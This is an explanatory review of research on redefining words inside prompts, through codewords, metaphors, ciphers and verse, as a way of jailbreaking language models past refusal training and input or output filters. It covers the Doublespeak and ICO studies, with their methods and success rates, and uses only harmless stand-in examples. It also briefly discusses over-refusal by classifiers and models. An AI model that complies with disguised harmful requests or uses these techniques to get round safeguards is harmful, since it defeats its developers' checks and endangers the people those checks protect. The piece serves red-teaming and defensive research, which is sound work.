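# Redefining words inside a prompt as an attack on the safety behavior of language models

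## What it means to redefine a word in a prompt, and what is being attacked

In-context redefinition means giving a word or symbol a new meaning inside a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model. For example, a user might write that "piano" will mean "bicycle" for the rest of the conversation, then ask how to repair a piano. A capable model will explain how to repair a bicycle. The redefinition doesn't change the model itself, and the new meaning lasts only until the conversation ends.

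Redefining a word in a prompt is usually a convenience. It becomes a security problem because developers train models to decline certain requests, and the training examples tend to name the forbidden subject. An attacker who renames the subject can send a request that looks harmless but that the model still interprets as the attacker intended. For example, suppose a developer has decided that its model must never explain how to fix a bicycle. An attacker could define "piano" to mean "bicycle" and then ask how to fix a piano.

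Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured something very close to the piano case. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a modestly sized open model, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence that would naturally end with the second word, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 words, the probability that the redefined word would come next rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. Part of the rise is probably priming, since a word that has just appeared in a prompt becomes more likely anyway, and the same effect showed up where the redefinition made no sense. But priming would not explain the fall in the ordinary word's probability, so the model was also applying the instruction.

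### How a model reads a word

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a token averaged about 0.7 of a word (Brown et al., *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Surface tokens are these words and pieces as they appear in the prompt, regardless of what they mean there.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer is the model's internal representation of the token at that layer. "Piano" starts with the same vector in a concert review and in a prompt that has just redefined it, but the two vectors diverge as they pass through the layers. In older language systems, each word had one fixed vector wherever it appeared. *In-Context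 Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) notes this difference in the background to its attack, which relies on representations changing with context.

In-context learning means picking up a task or pattern from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes). In one early demonstration, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each. Given that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote about one that an uncle had given as a gift. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote about people who "screeghed at each other", which is awkward but fits the definition. This handful of examples did not measure the ability, but it is at least six years old and required no special training.

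Binding means attaching a meaning from the prompt to a word. Binding a new meaning to "piano" ought to be harder than binding one to "Gigamuru", because "piano" already has a meaning that the prompt must override.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and filters

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, and refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful requests. The usual method, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like those they rate highly. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. They need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so their defenses usually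 lag behind new attacks.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, write it as a transformation. Take a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the safety-trained model $M_a$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ and sends the result, and the model returns a response $R_t$:

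$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R_t = M_a(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R_t, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge never sees the disguised prompt $P_j$, which matters a lot for redefinition. In the bicycle example, $T$ replaces "bicycle" with "piano" and supplies the new meaning. A judge who saw only the piano question would mark a page about inner tubes as a bad answer, even though the attack succeeded completely.

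Companies also put filters around the trained model. Many are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect a potentially harmful request or reply during an interaction and block the response. What a filter can catch depends on what it examines. An input filter reads the prompt, an output filter reads the reply, and an exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property such as harmfulness from the model's internal representations rather than from text.

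Filters can block harmless requests or let dangerous ones through, and developers choose which mistake they would rather have. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. To the user, this looks like over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Anthropic later trained a better classifier to stop a reported bypass, but it flagged ordinary coding and debugging work more often.

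Whether a model understands the piano question, whether it refuses, and what a filter detects are separate matters. The model understands the question, in the only sense that matters for the attack, if its answer is about bicycles. It might still refuse, depending on whether its refusal training taught it to react to the word "bicycle" or to bicycles under any name. The part of the computation that triggers refusals also may not have the new meaning available in time. An input filter that scans for "bicycle" will find the word once, in the definition, followed by a question about a musical instrument. An output filter may receive only some advice on oiling a piano's chain, which is odd but breaks no written rule.

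### The forms of redefinition, and which side they disguise

The simplest way to redefine a word is to state its new meaning, as with the piano. A prompt can also convey the meaning through usage alone. A few sentences about cycling to work on a piano and pumping up its tires leave little doubt that "piano" means "bicycle", although the word "bicycle" never appears. A metaphor or riddle gives clues, such as "the steel horse that eats no hay", and the model has to infer what they describe. A cipher changes the whole text by a rule. If every letter moves one place along the alphabet, "bicycle" becomes "cjdzdmf".

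It is unclear how much usage it takes to shift a word's meaning. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's test, a single sentence of odd usage with no stated definition hardly changed the model's predictions. Yona and colleagues needed very little usage to redirect a model five times the size. The difference in size probably explains part of this. The task may also matter, since the strange meaning is less necessary for finishing a sentence about a cat than for answering a question that makes no sense without it.

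People have long used similar methods to hide meanings from human and automated moderators. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded language on social media into 11 classes according to how a reader recovers the meaning. The classes include existing signs given a new meaning, roundabout description, metaphor, and reversible encodings such as simple ciphers, and one expression can combine several. A reassigned sign on TikTok works because a community has already learned it, but a prompt can define a new meaning and use it immediately, so a list of known code terms is not much help.

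*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has a class of "encoding and obfuscation" jailbreaks that is broader than redefinition. The class also includes misspellings and words broken up with punctuation, which change a word's spelling but not its meaning.

Attackers can disguise the request, the reply, or both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both kinds of attack when they tested an earlier Anthropic defense that had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Some attacks got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request in innocent-looking fragments through a longer text for the model to reassemble. Others got past the reply classifier by having the model answer in substitute names, metaphors or riddles.

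Anyone who recognizes Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, can read a reply disguised with it, even without seeing the prompt. When a reply uses a codeword, an ordinary or invented word that stands for another within one prompt, the reader needs the definition from that prompt. Without it, an instruction to tighten the spokes of a piano is just a strange sentence. This is why Cunningham and colleagues moved to an exchange classifier.

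### Why developers cannot simply ban it

Much ordinary work depends on redefining words, so a model that ignored redefinitions, or refused whenever it met one, would fail at that work.

Mathematics is the clearest case of stipulative definition, which gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people used the term before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) cites Gottlob Frege for the austere view that mathematics should allow no other kind. In algebra, "group" and "field" have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones, and a model has to use the technical meanings to do a first-year exercise.

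Lawyers also redefine words, with higher stakes. Contracts routinely open with definitions that govern the rest of the document, and statutes include their own. In 2022 a California appeal court agreed that the state's legal definition of "fish" was broad enough to include bees. The opinion rested on the text of the state's Endangered Species Act, as one of the lawyers who argued the case explains in Stanford Law School's *California Ruling That Bees Are Fish Is Sea Change for Environmental Law* (2022). A model asked to summarize the case has to use "fish" in the court's sense for the length of the conversation.

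Almost all programming involves redefinition, since a variable name means whatever the code last assigned to it. Some card games have house rules under which a joker counts as an ace. A translator has to read the German word "Rat" as "advice" or "council" and ignore its English meaning.

Some models already refuse too readily. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) shows cases in which a model refuses before it has identified the task, which may be only to translate or decrypt a passage. A general ban on redefining words would cause more refusals of this kind. It would also miss many attacks. Stated definitions and pages of scrambled letters are easy to spot, but a few sentences that use "piano" oddly could be a poem, a joke or a learner's English.

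### Two conditions for the attack

Redefining a word in a prompt does harm only when the model recovers the intended meaning and the safeguard, whether refusal training or a filter, misses it.

The idea goes back to Wei and colleagues, who in *Jailbroken* (2023) named one failure of safety training "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model can follow some prompts that its safety training never prepared it for. Their example was a request written in Base64. The second failure they named was competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's helpfulness against its caution, for instance by claiming that a request is for research. Redefinition does not need such a conflict, though an attacker can add one.

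The Base64 result comes from 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cipher text in its table of jailbreaks and notes that many current models now resist most of the methods listed, though new methods keep appearing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same diagnosis, that developers train capabilities on extensive data and safety on much less, and that safety training tends to overfit the patterns in its data.

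Either condition can fail on its own. Yona and colleagues sorted the replies to their attack into three groups. In some, the model took the codeword literally and gave a harmless answer, so it had not recovered the meaning. In others, it identified the hidden request and declined, so the safeguard had not missed it. The rest were successful attacks. In the Gemma 3 family, Google's open models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the smaller models struggled to infer the codeword's meaning. The larger ones inferred it readily, but they also became more likely to refuse as the prompt gave more examples of the codeword in use. This makes the two conditions harder to meet together, at least when the safeguard is the model's own refusal training, because context that clarifies the meaning also makes the model more likely to refuse, though it does not help a filter that never reads it.

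## How a model takes on a new meaning from the prompt

In 2023 there was some evidence that models would get worse at following redefinitions as they grew.

### Redefining pi

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. One of the 11 winning entries, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then asks a question about it that people find trivial. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the redefinition, and 3, which follows the usual meaning. The smallest models scored above chance, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the families it did no better than chance.

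McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to a strong prior. When the prompt conflicted with what models had learned in pretraining, larger models seemed to rely more on their pretraining. Small models may also have done well simply because the correct answer, 4, was the first digit of a number they had just read.

The same thing happened in code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) used prompts that swapped two built-in Python functions, so that "len" printed a value and "print" measured its length. Large models preferred the usual function names, which were now wrong. As late as February 2025, *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues) gave physical constants and units of measure new values and found that larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers.

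The best current models no longer have this problem with the original task. Wu and Xiao ran all 1,244 Redefine items on three recent models in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinitions, both models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had been responding to the definition. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on 63.0% of the items, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

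The cause of the difference is unclear. A lack of training in following instructions is an obvious possible cause, since most of the models in the 2023 contest had none. But on a sister task, which asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included, performance fell more steeply as models grew in some of the families that did have such training. Whatever the cause, it is no longer safe to assume that a leading model will fail to follow a clearly stated redefinition.

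### A stated meaning against later usage

The easiest case is a question right after a definition. In a longer prompt, the redefined word may appear again, and each use is further evidence of what it means. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested how well a stated definition holds up against a single later sentence.

In their basic test, the prompt held only an instruction and a sentence to finish. They then inserted one more sentence between the two, without comment, and measured the change:

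$$\Delta P(t) = P_{\text{sent}}(t) - P_{\text{no-sent}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is a candidate for the next word. $P_{\text{sent}}(t)$ is its average probability over ten different inserted sentences, and $P_{\text{no-sent}}(t)$ is its probability with nothing inserted. The instruction and the unfinished sentence are the same in both cases, so any priming from the instruction cancels out.

When a prompt tells a model to read "letter" as "mouse" and then gives it "The cat chased the tiny gray" to finish, the model favors "letter". Adding the single sentence "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense, undoes the redefinition, and the model favors "mouse" again. Under one wording of the instruction, averaged over 56 word pairs, the added sentence changed the probability ($\Delta P$) of the ordinary word by +0.34 and that of the redefined word by −0.28.

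Goworek and Dubossarsky distinguish four ways the inserted sentence can relate to the instruction. In the last two rows of the table, the sentence to finish is about mailing something in an envelope, so "letter" is its natural ending.

| Relation | Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | Almost none |
| Competing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | The model goes back to "mouse" |
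| Contradicting | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | The model goes back to "letter" |
| Compatible | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" does not overtake it |

The contradicting sentence had the largest effect, probably because it implies the opposite of the instruction. The compatible sentence is milder because it shows that "mouse" can still mean the animal but leaves open what to call the thing in the envelope.

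Without any instruction, "The letter eats crumbs" made "mouse" about 5 percentage points more likely as the end of the sentence about the cat, and "letter" hardly more likely. A single odd sentence could therefore overturn a stated meaning that it contradicted, but couldn't establish a new meaning by itself.

I am cautious about these results because they come from one modestly sized model and 30 words, and many of the pairs cross parts of speech, such as "truth" with "run". The instruction is also about how to read a word, while the test measures which word the model writes. In one variant, Goworek and Dubossarsky told the model to change only how it interpreted the words and to keep producing them as usual, but the pattern of results stayed broadly the same. I therefore suspect that the completions partly reflect something cruder than a change of meaning, such as a tendency to reuse words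 in the roles where they last appeared.

Still, it is plausible that a model won't always follow a definition given in the prompt. If a prompt defines "piano" as "bicycle" and then mentions a piano recital, the word "recital" is evidence that "piano" has its usual meaning.

### How repeated usage changes a word's representation

One odd sentence had very little effect, but a prompt can use a word hundreds of times. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model as these uses accumulate.

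In one experiment, researchers arranged common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a grid. They then moved randomly from each word to one of its neighbors and listed the words they visited. They gave this list, without explanation, to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which had to continue it with a neighbor of the last word. Nothing about apples suggests that "apple" belongs beside "car", so the model had to learn the arrangement from the prompt.

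To see whether the model had formed a map of the grid, Park and colleagues averaged the internal representations of each word over a recent stretch of the prompt. They plotted the averages along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. The plot showed little of the grid when the prompt was short, but with a long prompt the words lay roughly in their grid positions. When the researchers arranged words in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By about layer 26 they had moved to opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

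Plots like these can mislead, so Park and colleagues also used a measure called Dirichlet energy. It is low when words that are neighbors on the map have similar representations:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$. Suppose "apple" and "bird" are both neighbors of "car" but not of each other, and each representation is a single number. With "apple" at 0, "car" at 1 and "bird" at 2, the energy is 4, because the sum counts each pair of neighbors twice. If "car" is at 2 and "bird" at 1 instead, the energy is 10.

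The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing legal steps, which suggests that the map came first. The improvement was slow at first and then suddenly sped up, and larger grids needed longer prompts to reach the fast phase. Park and colleagues suggest that the model carries out something like a search for the arrangement with the lowest energy. This fits the measurements but is still a hypothesis about the mechanism.

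Two studies tested whether models only copy steps they have already seen. Park and colleagues worked out how fast a model that did this would improve, and the curve didn't match the observed one. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly in Gemma-2-27B, using a grid of 36 words. On short walks that had not appeared earlier in the prompt, the model still gave higher scores to legal steps than to illegal ones. Adding the exact test walk to the earlier text made almost no difference. This rules out copying whole walks, although the individual steps could well have appeared before.

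Park and colleagues then tried words that already had a strong arrangement, the days of the week, which language models tend to represent as a circle in calendar order. They put the days in a scrambled ring and gave the model a long list of neighboring pairs from it. This time the calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

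This is probably because order is a large part of what the names of the days mean. The training data contains many texts in which Tuesday follows Monday, and very few that fix where "apple" stands in relation to "sand". Despite the old order, the model chose legal steps around the scrambled ring quite accurately when given enough context. A word can evidently carry its old and new meanings at the same time. Yona and colleagues built on this work when they traced their codewords through the layers of a model.

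### Encoding a meaning and acting on it

A model encodes a meaning if an observer can recover that meaning from its internal representations, and acts on the meaning if the meaning changes its answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models can encode a meaning without acting on it. They call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it helps cause the response there, and "inert" if it is present but does not contribute to the response.

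Their first experiment used the same kind of random walk with four open models, three from the Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B. In one version, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message along with a request for the next word, so a few other tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models did well in the first version but struggled in the second, where a longer walk didn't help. Yet their representations matched the map about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second.

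In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the smaller grid, the open models got about 40% right at best. This was a poor result, because for a rule that moved only one place, choosing at random among the neighbors seen in the walk would have scored about a third. When the prompt instead listed each word with its coordinates, some models got more than 75% right. These models could learn the rule but had trouble using a map that they had only inferred. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' representations matched the grid less well in the examples than in the earlier walk.

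Models that write out their reasoning did somewhat better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt described the grid explicitly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash model got almost everything right. Newer models may well handle grids they have to infer, too.

With the days of the week, by contrast, the old meaning dominated the representations, but the model still acted on the new one. A probe can therefore detect a codeword's new meaning when the answer doesn't depend on it, or find the old meaning dominant when the model is using the new one. To find out which meaning the answer depends on, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes too.

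This doesn't mean that redefinition attacks should usually fail. A map of 16 or 25 words is a lot for a model to infer and keep track of, but "piano means bicycle" is one link between two things the model already knows about, and the prompt can state it directly.

### Words with no earlier meaning

A model should learn an invented word from example sentences more easily than it learns a new meaning for a familiar word, because an invented word has no earlier meaning to override. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3 8B, a model from 2024, on invented words. They replaced a real word with "dax" in a few sentences, such as "People dax on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The model saw four unknown words, each used in four such sentences, and had to choose which one belonged in a new sentence. It was right 78% of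 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some of that success may have come from matching topics, because a new sentence about skiing resembles other sentences about skiing whatever "dax" means. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which one sentence showed the new word's part of speech and the later sentences were about something else. The model scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

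A little training raised the two scores to 87% and 83%. The training changed only the vectors of two special tokens, one standing for the unknown word and one separating the sentences. This suggests to me that the model already had most of the ability, and that "dax", which the model may have associated with something else, was a poor way to bring it out.

Studies of newer models have used real neologisms. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of new Korean words, found that most models wrote better definitions when they saw an example of the word in use, and that the definitions improved more in meaning than in style. In *KoAGE* (2026), another Korean test, a usage example raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for institutional terms and by 20 or 21 points in the other two subject areas. Definitions helped less when a word looked familiar. When models were asked how such a word had been formed,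 they tended to keep their existing analysis even after reading the correct definition.

### What makes a binding strong or weak

An earlier meaning makes binding harder, and this is still true of the strongest models when they have to work without a definition. For their main experiment, Wu and Xiao made up specialist vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms were invented words, some were common words with a new meaning, and some were common words in their usual sense. They asked multiple-choice questions about each kind, first without definitions:

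| Kind of term | Wrong answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Common word in its usual sense | 15% | 4% |

The mistakes on redefined common words were also hard to notice. DeepSeek's stated confidence somewhat predicted its errors on invented words, but was no better than chance at predicting those on redefined words. A familiar word like "piano" doesn't alert readers that they are missing something, as an invented word like "dax" does.

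DeepSeek's accuracy over all the made-up terms rose from 70% to 97% when the prompt included the original definition, but only to 71% when the model wrote its own definition from what it already knew. Supplied definitions helped less in a test on commercial contracts, where they raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra from 79% to 84% and left about half of its original errors in place. Some of the test questions were faulty, and some definitions depended on other parts of the contract, such as a redacted exhibit. A definition therefore works best when it is complete and the question depends on little else.

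Examples in a prompt can lead a model away from a rule even when they are consistent with it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used prompts that attached made-up endings to made-up words. In one of them, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must give the form for many big wugs. Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example answers "wug-or-um".

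Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the correct form, six clearly preferred the copy and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B, an older open model, copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, combined the endings correctly. Yang and colleagues also edited the models' internal representations to match a different request. The Pythia models had encoded enough of the request to change their answers accordingly when the prompt already contained the form they now needed, but they rarely did so when they had to build it.

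The ability appeared late in training. At some point between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of pretraining, the request began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the nearest example did. The model didn't choose the correct form more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the form without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion. This helps to explain why tests of size alone have given conflicting results. A larger model has learned the usual meanings of words more strongly, but it has often also had more of the training that lets it override them.

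The kind of training matters too. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on another billion tokens of text that included natural passages defining a term and then using it. This did not help with the endings, but training on documents that defined endings and then tested the model on them did. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote real documents into exercises in applying definitions, and training on these made the same model better at following prompts that gave category labels new meanings. Developers have good reason to train this skill because models need it to work with contracts and code, so weak binding of words to new meanings is unlikely to protect future models from redefinition attacks.

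## Replacing single words with codewords

A single word is often enough to reveal that a request is harmful. An attacker can replace that word with a codeword and add a few sentences that use the codeword in a way that implies its new meaning.

Yona and colleagues call this attack Doublespeak and also demonstrated it with harmless words. They took sentences about cakes and changed every "cake" to "zebra", so that a bakery displayed a three-tier zebra and a man blew out the candles on his zebra. When they asked ChatGPT how to make a zebra, it gave them a cake recipe. The animal meaning of "zebra" may not have disappeared completely, since the recipe alternated vanilla and chocolate batter to make stripes. But zebra cake is a real kind of cake, so this pair of words was probably easy to swap.

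Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, could interpret two codewords at once. After sentences in which "sleep" meant "bake" and "truck" meant "cake", it answered a question about how to "sleep a truck" with advice about dough and a preheated oven. It also used the codewords in its answer, so someone who saw only the answer would read about sleeping a truck.

The added sentences matter because removing the revealing word also removes information the model needs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmful requests and replaced the word most likely to trigger a refusal. Small open models then refused less often, but their answers became only slightly more harmful, by at most 0.04 on an automated safety judge's score. The models probably could no longer identify what some of the requests were about.

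### Doublespeak on AdvBench

Yona and colleagues ran their main test on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Many of these contain several alarming terms, so the researchers first simplified each request to have only one. They then replaced that term with "potato" and preceded the request with sentences that used "potato" in the same sense.

Attack success rate usually means the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. Yona and colleagues instead use the term for an average score. Their judge, a language model, gave a refusal 0 and any other reply up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it was. A result of 75% could therefore mean that three quarters of the requests got excellent answers, or that all of them got fairly good ones.

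Llama-3.3-70B scored 75% with a single sentence of context, compared with 28% when it received the harmful requests directly. Trying ten different amounts of context for each request raised the overall score to 90%. The commercial models resisted much better, with GPT-4o scoring 31%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16% and OpenAI's o1 15%. Other published attacks had scored as high as 98% on GPT-4o, so codewords were not an especially strong attack on that model. All four models date from 2024.

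The choice of codeword made almost no difference. Yona and colleagues tried five nouns, five pronouns, five adjectives and five verbs, and the average score for each group was between 52% and 56%.

They also published single successful examples from newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These show that the attack could work on such models, but not how often. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the hidden request, then ended the same reply by saying it would not give such instructions.

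### Why more context can backfire

In the Gemma 3 tests, whether more sentences helped the attack depended on the size of the model. The smaller models needed more sentences to interpret the codeword, and often misinterpreted it anyway. The largest model needed only one, and adding more mainly led it to refuse.

Both kinds of failure also occurred with Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, it missed the hidden meaning and wrote a lesson plan on washing, drying and storing potatoes. In another, it recognized the meaning and declined in one short sentence.

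Yona and colleagues suggest that when a prompt gives little context, a codeword carries a mixture of its old and new meanings. The new meaning may then be strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal, until further sentences of context make it strong enough to do so.

A simpler explanation is that the model may be reacting to the words around a codeword rather than to the codeword's meaning. Suppose a model has learned to refuse questions about bicycles, and a prompt mentions someone who rode a piano to work. A capable model can guess what "piano" means. If the prompt also mentions helmets, pedals, flat tires and bike lanes, the meaning becomes unmistakable, but those words often appear in questions about bicycles and could prompt a refusal on their own. The Gemma results fit both explanations.

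This complicates the comparison between Llama and the commercial models, because Yona and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fixed context far longer than the one that worked best on Llama. If these models behaved like the largest Gemma model, the long context may have caused some of their refusals, and their low scores would overstate how well they resist codewords in general.

### How often the meaning gets through

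Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICO*, measured how often models understand a hidden request, separately from whether they answer it. They took 120 harmful requests from three standard collections, replaced the harmful terms with neutral labels, and had a language model write ten contexts for each request, which gave 1,200 prompts for each of four models. They then asked each model what the prompts meant and compared its interpretation with the original request.

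Suppose the original request is about repairing a bicycle. Recovery is low if the model doesn't connect the label with bicycles. It is partial if the model realizes the label means a bicycle but thinks the user wants to buy one. It is full if the model understands the user wants to repair a bicycle.

| Model | Low recovery | Partial recovery | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 32.9% | 46.6% | 20.5% |
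| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.6% | 38.8% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 41.8% | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.8% | 32.3% | 32.0% |

A typical context therefore conveyed the whole request less than a third of the time. The labels had no everyday meaning for the model to override, so an ordinary word such as "potato" might convey it even less often. But three of the four models are the small, cheap versions in their families, and larger models may be better at working out what is meant.

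All four models gave more harmful answers when they understood the request better. Between low and full recovery, the share of prompts that drew a complete harmful answer rose by 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. On at least one model, then, fully understanding the request made almost no difference to whether the attack succeeded completely, presumably because something else, such as refusal, still prevented it.

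These figures don't prove that clearer contexts cause more harmful answers. Some requests may be both easier to guess and less likely to be refused, which would produce the same pattern even if the context had no effect on refusal. But there is some evidence of a causal link. Zhu and colleagues found that refining the contexts raised the share of complete harmful answers to between 57.5% and 99% on five models.

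They also reran Doublespeak on 200 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful test requests. They counted a reply as a full success only if it gave enough information to carry out the original request, and as at least a partial success if it gave something useful.

| Model | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.5% | 40.5% |
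| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 46.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0% | 66.0% |

The result for Llama is far below the 75% that Yona and colleagues reported for the same model. This test used stricter scoring and different requests, which had not been cut down to one harmful term each. It is unclear how much each difference mattered, but the 75% is clearly not a general estimate of how often codewords work on this model. Newer models do not always resist better. DeepSeek V4-Flash, from 2026, gave full answers more than twice as often as Llama.

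### Is one sentence enough?

One earlier result seems to conflict with Doublespeak. When Goworek and Dubossarsky gave a model one sentence that used a word oddly, with no definition, the model's choice of words hardly changed. Yet on Llama, Yona and colleagues got their best Doublespeak result with a single sentence.

The difference in model size probably isn't the whole explanation. Doublespeak scored 88% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is smaller than the Qwen model Goworek and Dubossarsky used, but it may have used more than one sentence of context.

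The tasks also differ. A request that uses a codeword often makes no sense if read literally, and its other words may hint at the codeword's meaning. For example, a reader could guess what "piano" means in "How do I pump up the tires on my piano?" without any context. Yona and colleagues replaced only one term in each request, so the model could infer the term's meaning from the rest of the request as well as from the single added sentence.

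Perhaps the most important difference is that Goworek and Dubossarsky measured whether the model would write the odd word, whereas a codeword attack needs the model only to understand the word when the user writes it. They acknowledge this and suggest tasks that would test the two abilities separately. For example, researchers could show a model the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" and ask it how to keep letters out of a kitchen. If it recommended mousetraps, it would have understood the new meaning, even if it would never call a mouse a letter.

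Zhu and colleagues' measurements fall between the two results. They usually gave one sentence of context for each hidden term, and Llama-3.3-70B recovered the full request in about a quarter of cases. In another 39%, it identified the hidden term but misunderstood the request in some way. So a single sentence can convey a new meaning to this model, but a randomly written one often doesn't.

### Metaphors and poems

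A metaphor can replace a whole situation rather than a single word. If a horse stands for a bicycle, then grooming stands for oiling the chain, and a lost shoe stands for a flat tire. A model that understands the comparison can apply what it knows about one situation to the other.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *from Benign import Toxic*, built an attack that uses metaphors to exploit this ability. It got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 92% of 240 HarmBench requests within three tries. When the researchers removed the metaphors but still adapted the attack's questions over several turns, the success rate fell to 53%.

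This attack relies less on concealment than a codeword does, because the conversation presents both sides of the comparison. It disguises the task as explaining an analogy, and the model's explanation reveals information about the harmful side. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 92% figure is mostly of historical interest.

Poems have also worked on many models. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and reported average success rates of 62% for poems written by people and about 43% for requests that a language model had turned into verse. A poem usually swaps blunt words for imagery, but it also changes the text's rhythm, word order and apparent purpose, so these averages don't show which change matters.

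Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to separate these changes in one open model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of about 1,200 requests in prose and to 46.9% of the same requests in verse. They then added or removed poetic features in 30 pairs of prose and verse. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of the 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven cases an explicit word had been replaced with a softer one to make the lines rhyme.

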